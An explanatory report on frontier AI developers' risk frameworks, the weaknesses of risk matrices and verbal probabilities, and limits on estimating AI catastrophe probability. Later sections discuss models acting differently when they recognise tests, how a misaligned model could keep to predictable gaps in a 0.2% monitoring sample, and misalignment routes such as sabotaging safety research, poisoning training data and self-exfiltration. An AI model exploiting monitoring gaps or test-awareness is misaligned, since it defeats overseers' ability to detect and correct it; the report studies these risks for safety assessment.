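| Impact | Present in words, such as harm on the scale of COVID-19 | Present: over 50 deaths or $1 billion | Partly present: "significant" or "severe" |
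| Time to intolerable harm | Absent | Absent | Implied once: manipulation does harm more slowly |
| Dependencies | Implied: society's reliance on AI can create the risk | Absent | Absent |
| Safeguards | Present | Present | Present |
| Owner | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer for the whole report | Legal entities and committees; none for each risk | An unnamed "governance function" |
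| Acceptance rule | Benefits must justify risks; no fixed limit | No deployment above "acceptable levels" | Acceptable below all thresholds; a judgement above them |
| Review trigger | Every 3 to 6 months; sooner for much riskier models | Reconsidered every 6 months, or after a material change | A material gain in ability; framework reviewed yearly |

Developers are most thorough about scenarios and safeguards, which suits a field where it is already difficult to know what a model can do. They are less thorough about who is responsible for each risk. Anthropic names two people who must approve the whole assessment, but none of the frameworks makes a particular person responsible for an individual risk, such as noticing when a filter against biological misuse stops working. The GovAI researcher similarly criticizes Google for not saying who can block a release or what happens when internal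 teams disagree. The companies may well record such arrangements in unpublished registers.

The two rows from impact analysis are nearly empty. None of the companies states how long a dangerous model could run, or a stolen one circulate, before the harm became intolerable. Google's remark about manipulation comes closest, but the company uses it to decide how strongly to protect a model from theft, not to set a deadline.

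Anthropic comes closest to recording a dependency. It warns that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might manipulate the evidence. Those assessments would then depend on the systems they were meant to assess, much as the payment company's recovery depended on encryption keys held by a supplier that was also out of action.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act now shape these documents. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and companies can sign a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. In a sample framework based mainly on the Code, METR describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

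Signatories to the Code must also estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may give the estimate in words or numbers, using a score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable format. A developer could therefore comply by rating a risk as "unlikely" and its impact as "high".

Signatories must also decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. They normally define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and they must leave a safety margin. They may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. OpenAI's tiers and references to safety margins follow this scheme closely.

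SB 53 requires a developer to publish how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, and reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The law does not require a probability estimate. OpenAI's figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from the law's definition of catastrophic risk, although the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. These figures define how severe an incident must be for the law to cover it, but not how likely one may be before a company has to stop.

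Neither text sets a maximum acceptable risk, so each developer writes its own rule, and California can fine a developer for breaking it. The threat of fines may encourage vague wording, because a regulator could more easily test a promise to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 100,000 than a promise to keep risk acceptable.

Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for legal compliance, possibly because a company can revise or miss its more ambitious goals with less legal risk when they are in a voluntary policy. The GovAI researcher considers the separate documents unnecessary.

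### Why developers use thresholds instead of scores

OpenAI explains that its tiers describe concrete things a model might do or help someone do. A developer can test such abilities before release. It cannot run a test to find out how many people want to spread a disease or could obtain the materials. A simplified formula separates the two:

added harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success

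Google's rule is that a model below every threshold is acceptable. The reasoning is that a model that does not increase an attacker's chance of success adds no harm, whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. A company can therefore apply the rule without estimating the number of attackers.

Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer put off estimating likelihood. Suppose the model raises an attack's chance of success by one percentage point. Ten attempts a year would then lead to one extra successful attack per decade on average, and a thousand attempts would lead to ten every year. To judge whether its safeguards are good enough, the developer needs some idea of how many people will try to get past them. OpenAI is in this position with Astra's cyberattack abilities.

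Thresholds, like the scores in a risk register, also help companies decide where to focus. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes judgement, although thresholds rest on better evidence than estimates of how many attacks to expect. OpenAI notes that its tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but that a model that passes them may still lack it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Google likewise expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing.

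### How the frameworks compare with other industries

In October 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared the frameworks with international risk management standards. In December, SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them.

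Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 52% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Almost all the frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, did not specify which AI abilities would lead the company to pause development, and had no systematic way of looking for unknown risks.

The scores measure what companies have published, so a developer with good internal practices and a short public document would score badly. They also depend on SaferAI's view that methods from fields such as nuclear power are suitable for AI. The 52% figure depends less on that view, because it counts only practices that at least one AI company had already adopted.

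All the 2026 documents described above came out after the assessment. They add regular Risk Reports, earlier thresholds and an explicit claim to estimate probability, but they still set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Anthropic has also weakened its commitment to pausing.

### The dispute over Anthropic's version 3

In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that this approach continued through version 2.2. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, replaced the general promise with plans for Anthropic itself and separate recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

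Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two careless developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careful one adds 0.2, for a total of about 2.2%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 2%. Stopping makes the world more dangerous only if it raises the others' combined risk by more than 0.2 points, perhaps because they no longer have good safety research to copy. Their combined risk could also fall, since they may take fewer risks with one less competitor to beat. Anthropic's policy doesn't estimate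 either effect.

Another difficulty is that every developer can use the same argument. Google, too, says that its recommended security levels will have limited value unless the whole field adopts them. If each company waits for the others, none stops, even if all would prefer a general pause.

Anthropic makes two conditional promises to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, the situation that led Anthropic to change the policy. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

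Anthropic's other reason is that fixed lists of safeguards for future models proved too rigid. Its early experience partly supports this. The first policy required tests every three months and a safety margin based on a sixfold increase in computing power. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not reliably predict such a margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

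The same episode also shows why precise rules are useful, since Anthropic could identify its lapses only because its policy set numerical requirements. A failure to make a "strong argument" is harder to detect, especially when the people judging the argument also run the company.

Criticism of Anthropic's wider strategy continued through the year. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, and its president, Max Tegmark, condemned the company in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build itself.

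Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This supports Anthropic's claim that it can slow down without a binding promise. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, whereas the 2023 policy would have required it to wait until its safeguards were adequate.

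## How well do likelihood-times-impact scores rank risks?

Likelihood-times-impact scores can separate trivial risks from serious ones when the risks are broadly alike, but they often rank unlike risks in the wrong order. Most of the scores' faults would remain even if every likelihood and impact estimate were accurate, so those faults don't depend on whether anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

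### What a single number discards

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario has a description, a probability and a measure of damage, which together form a triplet. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

risk = {(scenario 1, probability 1, damage 1), (scenario 2, probability 2, damage 2), …}

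In "On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (1981), Kaplan and Garrick call it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, and prefer "probability and consequence". An invented example shows the difference. A company with $10 million in reserves faces three scenarios, no two of which can happen in the same year.

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss | Probability × loss | Chance of losing at least this much |
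|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short outage | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | 11.01% |
| Warehouse fire | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 | 1.01% |
| Theft of all customer records | 0.01% | $1 billion | $100,000 | 0.01% |

Multiplying likelihood by impact gives the three scenarios the same score. But the company could absorb the outage, the fire would use up its reserves, and the theft would cause a loss many times larger than it could survive. The last column keeps this information. Kaplan and Garrick plot such figures as a "risk curve", which gives the chance of a loss at or above each size. The expected loss of $300,000 a year is the mean of that curve, but they argue that the risk is the whole curve.

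Analysts are rarely sure how often each scenario would occur, so Kaplan and Garrick draw a family of curves instead of one. For example, an analyst might be 90% confident that the true frequencies are no higher than those on a particular curve. They also add a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes risk similarly, by the probability distribution of its outcomes.

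A set of curves is harder to rank than a list of numbers. If one reactor design would have more small accidents and another more large ones, their curves cross, and neither design is riskier at every size of loss. Analysts can still rank them by deciding how much worse a large loss is than a small one, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that reducing each curve to a single number loses a great deal of information.

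Expected loss is still a sensible basis for ranking losses that are small and frequent enough to average out, such as stolen laptops. It is also the standard by which most critics judge risk matrices. Users want a matrix to rank risks by expected loss, but matrices often fail to do so because users multiply grades instead of probabilities and losses.

### How grades can reverse the order

Suppose a company uses these bands:

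| Grade | Yearly likelihood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $1 million |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 4 | 50% to 90% | $100 million to $1 billion |
| 5 | Over 90% | Over $1 billion |

It then assesses two risks, whose probabilities and losses it happens to know exactly:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 0.9% | 40% |
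| Loss | $900 billion | $9 million |
| Score | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Expected loss per year | $8.1 billion | $3.6 million |

Risk B has the higher score, although the expected loss from Risk A is 2,250 times larger. This happens because the bands compress differences in impact much more than differences in likelihood. Risk B is about 44 times as likely as Risk A, and its likelihood grade is 3 times as high. Risk A would cost 100,000 times as much as Risk B, but its impact grade is only 2.5 times as high, so the difference in likelihood grades decides the order.

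Much of the misranking comes from the open-ended top band. A $2 billion loss with the same 0.9% chance as Risk A would also score 5, although the loss is 450 times smaller. Real matrices have the same feature. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) describes an oil industry matrix whose top band starts at $20 million. That matrix would give the same grade to a $20 million accident and one costing $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP.

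Assessors may narrow the scale further by avoiding its ends. In six papers with enough detail to check, Thomas and colleagues found that 83% of likelihood grades fell in the middle of the scale, compared with 52% of impact grades. *Risk matrix input data biases* (Smith, Siefert and Drain, 2009) also found likelihood grades bunched towards the centre in industry data.

Multiplying the grades is invalid even without this bunching. Grades are ordinal, which means they give only an order, like finishing places in a race. Grade 4 is worse than grade 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The company could relabel its top impact grade from 5 to 10 without changing the order of the grades. Risk A would then score 10 and move ahead of Risk B, although neither risk had changed. The ranking therefore depends partly on the choice of labels. Thomas and colleagues could find no mathematical theory that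 permits the multiplication.

Multiplying the grades also ranks rare catastrophes too low. Suppose that each band on both scales is ten times as large as the one below it. A risk graded 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact then has roughly the same expected loss as a risk graded 3 for both, because it is one-hundredth as likely but does a hundred times as much damage. Yet the first risk scores 5 and the second scores 9. Among risks with similar expected losses, the score is highest for those in the middle of both scales.

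### Rankings that depend on the design of the scale

Thomas and colleagues reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that recommended risk matrices as good practice. Most gave worse risks higher numbers, but five used 1 for the worst. The direction of the numbering should make no difference. To test this, Thomas and colleagues scored a published example about drilling a well both ways, on scales from 1 to 6. The losses in the table are the midpoints of ranges, and the researchers assumed an upper limit for the cost of a blowout.

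| Outcome | Chance | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) | $1.2 million (third) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) | $1.25 million (second) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) | $2.5 million (first) |

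The usual numbering ranks the three outcomes in the opposite order to their expected losses. The blowout comes last, so a manager working down the list would deal with it only after the other two. The reverse numbering puts it first.

The ranking also depends on where the boundaries between grades fall. Thomas and colleagues fixed the upper limit of the first likelihood band at 1% and made each later limit a constant multiple of the one before. When they raised that multiple from 2.15 to 2.20, loss of well control fell from first place to last, because one boundary moved from 9.9% to 10.6% and a 10% chance dropped a grade. There is no engineering reason to prefer either multiple.

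### What a consistent matrix can do

Many registers use colours alongside scores or in place of them, usually green for low priority, yellow for medium and red for high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these matrices. The blog Eight to Late, in *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), sets out three conditions that he thinks a reasonable matrix should meet:

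- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a risk whose likelihood and impact both rise steadily cannot jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size have the same colour. No grid can achieve this completely, because lines of equal risk are curves that cut across its cells, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

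Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets all these conditions. The cell with the highest likelihood and impact is red, the lowest-likelihood row and the lowest-impact column are green, and the other three cells are yellow.

A company that follows Cox's conditions must give its lowest priority to any catastrophe it considers unlikely enough for the green bottom row, however many people it would kill. Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1 and have three equal bands. A risk with a likelihood of 0.01 and an impact of 0.9 has a size of 0.009. A risk with a likelihood and impact of 0.3 has a size of 0.09, ten times as large, and falls in the green corner. If the cell for rare and severe events were red, some red risks would be smaller than some green ones. The other conditions rule out yellow for that cell, so it must be green. The company could colour it red anyway, but red would no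 longer mean a larger expected loss than green.

A consistent matrix also settles few comparisons. On the three-by-three grid, colours guarantee the order of two risks only if one is red and the other green. If risks fall evenly across the nine cells, the chance that a random pair is of this kind is:

2 × (5/9) × (1/9) ≈ 12%

Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of random pairs of risks (for example, less than 10%). The colours may still put other pairs in the right order, but this isn't guaranteed. Looking at the grades as well lets someone rank more pairs reliably, since a risk with higher grades on both scales is always larger. The hard cases are pairs like Risk A and Risk B, where one risk is more likely and the other is more severe.

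In practice, matrices often fail to meet even Cox's modest conditions. Thomas and colleagues reviewed 30 papers and found that all of them broke at least one. In eight, the layout allowed a risk in a yellow cell to have a larger expected loss than risks in red cells.

### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox's most striking result concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. This pattern is common, according to Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, partly because risk managers have worked to make the most serious events rare. They explain Cox's argument with a two-by-two matrix and a set of risks that all lie on one line:

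likelihood = z − severity

Suppose that z, the sum of a risk's likelihood and severity, is 0.75, and that the matrix divides each scale at 0.5. A risk with a severity of 0.4 then has a likelihood of 0.35. Both values are below 0.5, so the matrix rates the risk low, although its size (likelihood times severity) is 0.14. A risk with a severity of 0.7 has a likelihood of 0.05. The matrix rates it medium because its severity is above 0.5, but its size is only 0.035. When the sum is 0.75, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so a manager who used the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

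A falling line does not always have this effect. If z is 1.2, the same matrix rates some risks high and the rest medium, and every high risk is larger than every medium one. The effect depends on where the risks lie relative to the boundaries, which a company usually cannot check without the probabilities and losses that the matrix was meant to replace.

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They took most of the frequencies from Canadian blood donors and judged severity themselves on a scale from 10 to 100,000. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), yet the matrix still put every infection it rated medium above every one it rated low, though the low ones differed from each other by a factor of up to 1,000. The researchers found reversals only after adding four invented cases based on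 a curve fitted to the data. This is fairly weak evidence of harm in practice, since the real infections fell into only two of the matrix's four risk levels, which left few chances for a reversal.

The same data illustrate Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying frequency by severity. Epstein–Barr virus was carried by 90% of donors and HIV by only about one in a million, but the researchers judged HIV to be 1,000 times as severe. Epstein–Barr virus therefore scores 900 times as high as HIV. If they had judged HIV to be a million times as severe, it would have scored higher than Epstein–Barr virus, and infection counts can't be used to determine which severity figure is right.

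### What readers understand by "unlikely"

Registers and risk reports often give likelihoods in words, which adds another source of error. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 people to read statements from US intelligence reports containing phrases such as "very likely" and "unlikely", and to give the range of probabilities they thought the writers meant. They then compared the answers with the official definitions.

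When people saw only the words, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. A link to a table of definitions raised this to only 39%, and fewer than half of those given the link opened it. Printing the numbers in brackets after each phrase raised the overlap to 66%. "Unlikely" produced the worst match of the four phrases tested.

The gap can be much wider for rare events. European Commission guidelines for medicine labels reserve "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands such terms. The average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, so even the lowest average was 70 times the top of the official range.

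Official scales also define the same words differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for anything below 33%, while the flood entry in the first section used it for 1% to 5%. Thomas and colleagues found that "frequent" meant more than once a year in one oil and gas paper and more than once a decade in another.

Anthropic's Risk Reports can be misread in the same way because they use phrases such as "very unlikely" without a set scale. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines figures from several earlier studies, which show that people take "very unlikely" to mean about 12% on average. A reader who understood it that way would think Anthropic saw a one-in-eight chance of the harm, which is presumably far more than the company intends.

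AI systems do not remove the ambiguity of words like "possible". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to assign probabilities to eleven such expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher probabilities. On average, they took "possible" to mean about 51%, compared with 37% for people.

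### Do the repairs work?

Few critics think companies should stop discussing risks in a structured way. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first. Vatanpour and colleagues oppose abandoning matrices altogether, because building one can start a useful discussion of what might go wrong. They want the results to inform decisions without dictating them. Even Thomas and colleagues, who recommend replacing matrices, accept that using one may be better than doing nothing.

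Registers also give each risk an owner and a review date. A company could keep these benefits without multiplying grades, by holding the same meeting and filling in every column except the score. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. But the case against matrices is mostly mathematical, and there is little evidence on how much they worsen companies' decisions.

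The score itself can be improved in several ways. Applied to Risks A and B, the main repairs give these results:

| Method | Risk A | Risk B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the grades | 5 | 6 | Wrong order |
| Add the grades | 6 | 5 | Right order, but almost level |
| Multiply labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 | 625 | 125 | Right order, but a fivefold gap |
| Use tenfold bands throughout and add the grades | 9 | 6 | Right order, with a gap of about a thousandfold |
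| Review extreme impacts separately | Own review | 6 | Risk B cannot displace Risk A |

Adding the grades instead of multiplying them is the easiest change. It gives the same order whichever end of the scale is numbered 1, so it would prevent the reversal in the drilling example. But it cannot correct badly chosen bands. On the original scales, the loss of drilling fluid would still come first with 9 points, ahead of the blowout and the loss of well control with 8 each.

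Labels that grow by multiplication rank risks in the same order as adding the grades, but they make the differences easier to see. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested such labels on 1,273 members of the British public. The likelihood bands came from the UK's national risk register, where each band is about five times as high as the one below. People who saw the bands labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 answered an average of 10.4 out of 18 comparison questions correctly, against 7.6 for those who saw them labelled 1 to 5. Making the cells larger towards the high-risk corner had much less effect.

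The experiment is good evidence that clearer labels help people read a matrix, though people who had them still got more than two fifths of the questions wrong. The participants were mostly unfamiliar with matrices and compared only one or two imaginary flood risks at a time. The experiment did not test whether clearer labels would help professionals with a long register choose better priorities.

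Logarithmic bands, in which each band is a fixed multiple of the one below, deal with the compression more directly. The tenfold scale in the table has five likelihood grades, from under 0.01% to over 10%, and six impact grades, the lowest covering $1 million to $10 million and the highest $100 billion to $1 trillion. Risk A gets 3 for likelihood and 6 for impact, and Risk B gets 5 and 1. The sum of the two grades corresponds to a range of expected losses. For instance, a total of 9 means between $100 million and $10 billion a year, if neither grade comes from an open-ended band.

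The ranking is still rough. Two risks with the same total can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss, and risks one point apart may be in the wrong order. Risks two or more points apart are always in the right order. Each axis must also cover the full range of possible outcomes, according to the Ministry of Defence. For a frontier developer, that range might run from a minor outage to the deaths of millions. On the likelihood axis, a bottom band of "under 0.01%" groups a chance of 1 in 20,000 with one of 1 in a billion. Adding more bands separates them, but only if assessors can tell such small probabilities apart. Anyone who can place a risk in the right tenfold band has already made a rough numerical estimate, and could multiply the probability by the loss instead.

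A separate track for extreme impacts avoids this difficulty. Any risk that could cause more than, say, $1 billion in losses or 50 deaths would get its own review, however unlikely it seems, so common minor risks could never push it down the list. The separate track would also remove rare catastrophes from the row that, by Cox's result, a consistent matrix would have to colour green.

The separate track does not rank the risks within it, so a company with twenty potential catastrophes still has to decide which to work on first. Almost any technology has some conceivable catastrophic outcome, so the track would fill up with far-fetched scenarios without a further test, such as the Frontier Model Forum's requirement of a credible path to harm. Managers could also keep a risk off the track by estimating the loss below the threshold, for example at $900 million.

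None of these repairs is enough for a company to decide how to spend its money. Cox argues that a matrix's categories cannot be the basis for effective spending, and Kaplan and Garrick hold that people can judge a risk only by also considering the costs and benefits of their options. Reducing the chance of Risk A from 0.9% to 0.8% would lower its expected loss by $900 million a year, which is 250 times the gain from eliminating Risk B. But if no available measure would reduce Risk A, the company should spend the money on Risk B, even though Risk B is far lower in a correct ranking.

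## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough to use?

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are good enough for some decisions, such as whether to buy a cheap safeguard, but too uncertain to show that a risk is below a strict limit. Informed people's estimates differ more than a hundredfold, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against. A better scoring method can't solve this problem, because it uses the same estimates as inputs.

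### What the record lacks

Frontier developers have no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. A record without catastrophes is some evidence of safety, but a short one rules out very little. Suppose people have used frontier models for four years without a catastrophe. Even if the yearly chance were 53%, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore rules out only yearly chances above 53%. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 in the same way would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

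Reviewers still treat the absence of past incidents as evidence of safety because they have nothing better. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are better evidence against harms that appear quickly than against slow ones, such as gradual sabotage of research.

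Developers have data on smaller incidents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran one challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs an AI agent acted against real targets on the internet, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That rate of about 8% applies only to this test, because AISI had removed the normal safeguards, deliberately given the models internet access, and used more than one model. The rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower, though nobody knows by how much. It is also unclear how often such an attack would become a catastrophe.

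Conditions change too fast to build up a long record. By the time a developer has a year of data on one model, it may have released several more capable ones and given them new tools. Its tests can also become obsolete. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic was less confident in one of its August assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability.

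Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic calls this possibility "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). The size of the problem depends on what share of dangerous models the tests would catch, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the reliability of the assessment. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of having dangerous goals, and the tests find nothing. If the tests catch 90% of such models, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If they catch only half, because the other half recognise that they are being tested, it falls to about 2.6%.

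The last thing missing is independence between failures. Engineers often get tiny probabilities by multiplying larger ones. If three safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a million. But if all three rely on the same AI model to spot trouble, a single flaw in that model could defeat them all, and the chance of all three failing together could be close to one in a hundred. In August, Anthropic disclosed a case of linked failures. According to ai.rud.is, a setting that turned off its biological-weapons filters for contractors also turned off the log of what the filters would have flagged.

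Independence is even less likely when the source of danger can plan. Anthropic's monitor samples only 0.2% of one class of internal traffic. If a misaligned model acted at random within that traffic, it would need about 350 actions before the monitor had an even chance of sampling one. But the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic acknowledges a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in the company's monitoring. A model that kept to those gaps could act thousands of times without raising its chance of detection.

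### Why rare events can dominate the average

A tail risk is a risk of extreme harm with a very low or unknown probability. Tail risks can account for most of the average loss when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that they become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, so the worst pandemic of a century can kill more people than all the others combined.

In the invented example below, each event kills 100 times as many people as the one above it but is only 20 times rarer.

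| Deaths | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| 1 million | 1 in 4,000 | 250 |
| 100 million | 1 in 80,000 | 1,250 |

The rarest event accounts for 80% of the 1,560 expected deaths a year. But 99.9% of centuries would pass without it, so an average over a hundred years of records would usually be much too low.

Now suppose the analyst adds human extinction, with 8 billion deaths and a yearly chance of one in a million. That adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, about five times as many as the rest of the table combined, so most of the total now depends on one guess about the probability of an event that has never happened. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the analyst should have added 80,000.

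Some of the AI scenarios that worry developers have a similarly wide range. In its August report, Anthropic considers what might happen if AI systems took over AI research and each generation sped up work on the next. It suggests that within a year the effect could be like scaling up AI development by a factor of a thousand to ten billion. The top of that range is ten million times the bottom. Harm would not necessarily grow in proportion, but an average over the range would depend mostly on how much weight the analyst gave to the upper end.

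### When the argument itself may be wrong

Analysts have no record of past cases to count, so they have to argue for a small probability, and the argument may contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) shows how to allow for such mistakes. Its main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists had argued that the collider had almost no chance of destroying the Earth, and the paper examines how much a reader should trust such a figure.

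Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first term is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, weighted by the chance that it is sound. The second does the same for a flawed argument. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that in that case the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a thousand:

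P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, which is eleven times the developer's figure. The possible flaw accounts for 91% of the total. Changing one number at a time shows which numbers matter.

| Change | If sound | Chance of a flaw | If flawed | Total, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 |
| The developer claims a much smaller risk | 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 |
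| Checking makes a flaw less likely | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
| A flaw would matter less | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 |

Making the claimed probability a thousand times lower reduces the total probability by only 9%, while checking the argument until a flaw is ten times less likely reduces it by 82%. A developer that wants to justify a very low rating should therefore look for errors in its argument rather than calculate the probability to more decimal places.

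Experts do make errors of this kind. American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, added to the explosion.

The method's weak point is its estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this estimate should be roughly what the reader would have believed without hearing the argument. For a new kind of AI system, people may disagree about that as much as about the original question. Someone who wants to block a technology could also make any safety argument look worthless by choosing a high number. The formula doesn't settle these disputes, but it shows that a claim of "one in a million" needs either an argument that is extremely unlikely to be flawed or other reasons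 to think a catastrophe unlikely.

A second argument helps if it rests on different assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. A second argument that shares a doubtful assumption with the first may add almost nothing.

### How Anthropic grades misalignment risk

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report breaks its estimate for one catastrophic risk into parts. The risk is that a model with wide access inside an organisation will tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make serious harm more likely later. Anthropic considers eight ways a model could do this, such as by sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, or copying itself to outside computers.

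The report then sorts misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is behaviour that Anthropic has reason to think its models already show. Unknown severe misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing in conditions so narrow that tests might miss it. For each kind, Anthropic factors the risk as follows:

risk = probability × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

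The last factor is the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic grades the factors in words, and in one case grades two of them together.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Unmitigated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High: Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No separate grade | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

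Factoring an estimate lets readers see which parts they disagree with. For example, thezvi mostly accepts that pervasive misalignment is unlikely but rejects the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent the resulting harm, because undetected misalignment is hard to guard against.

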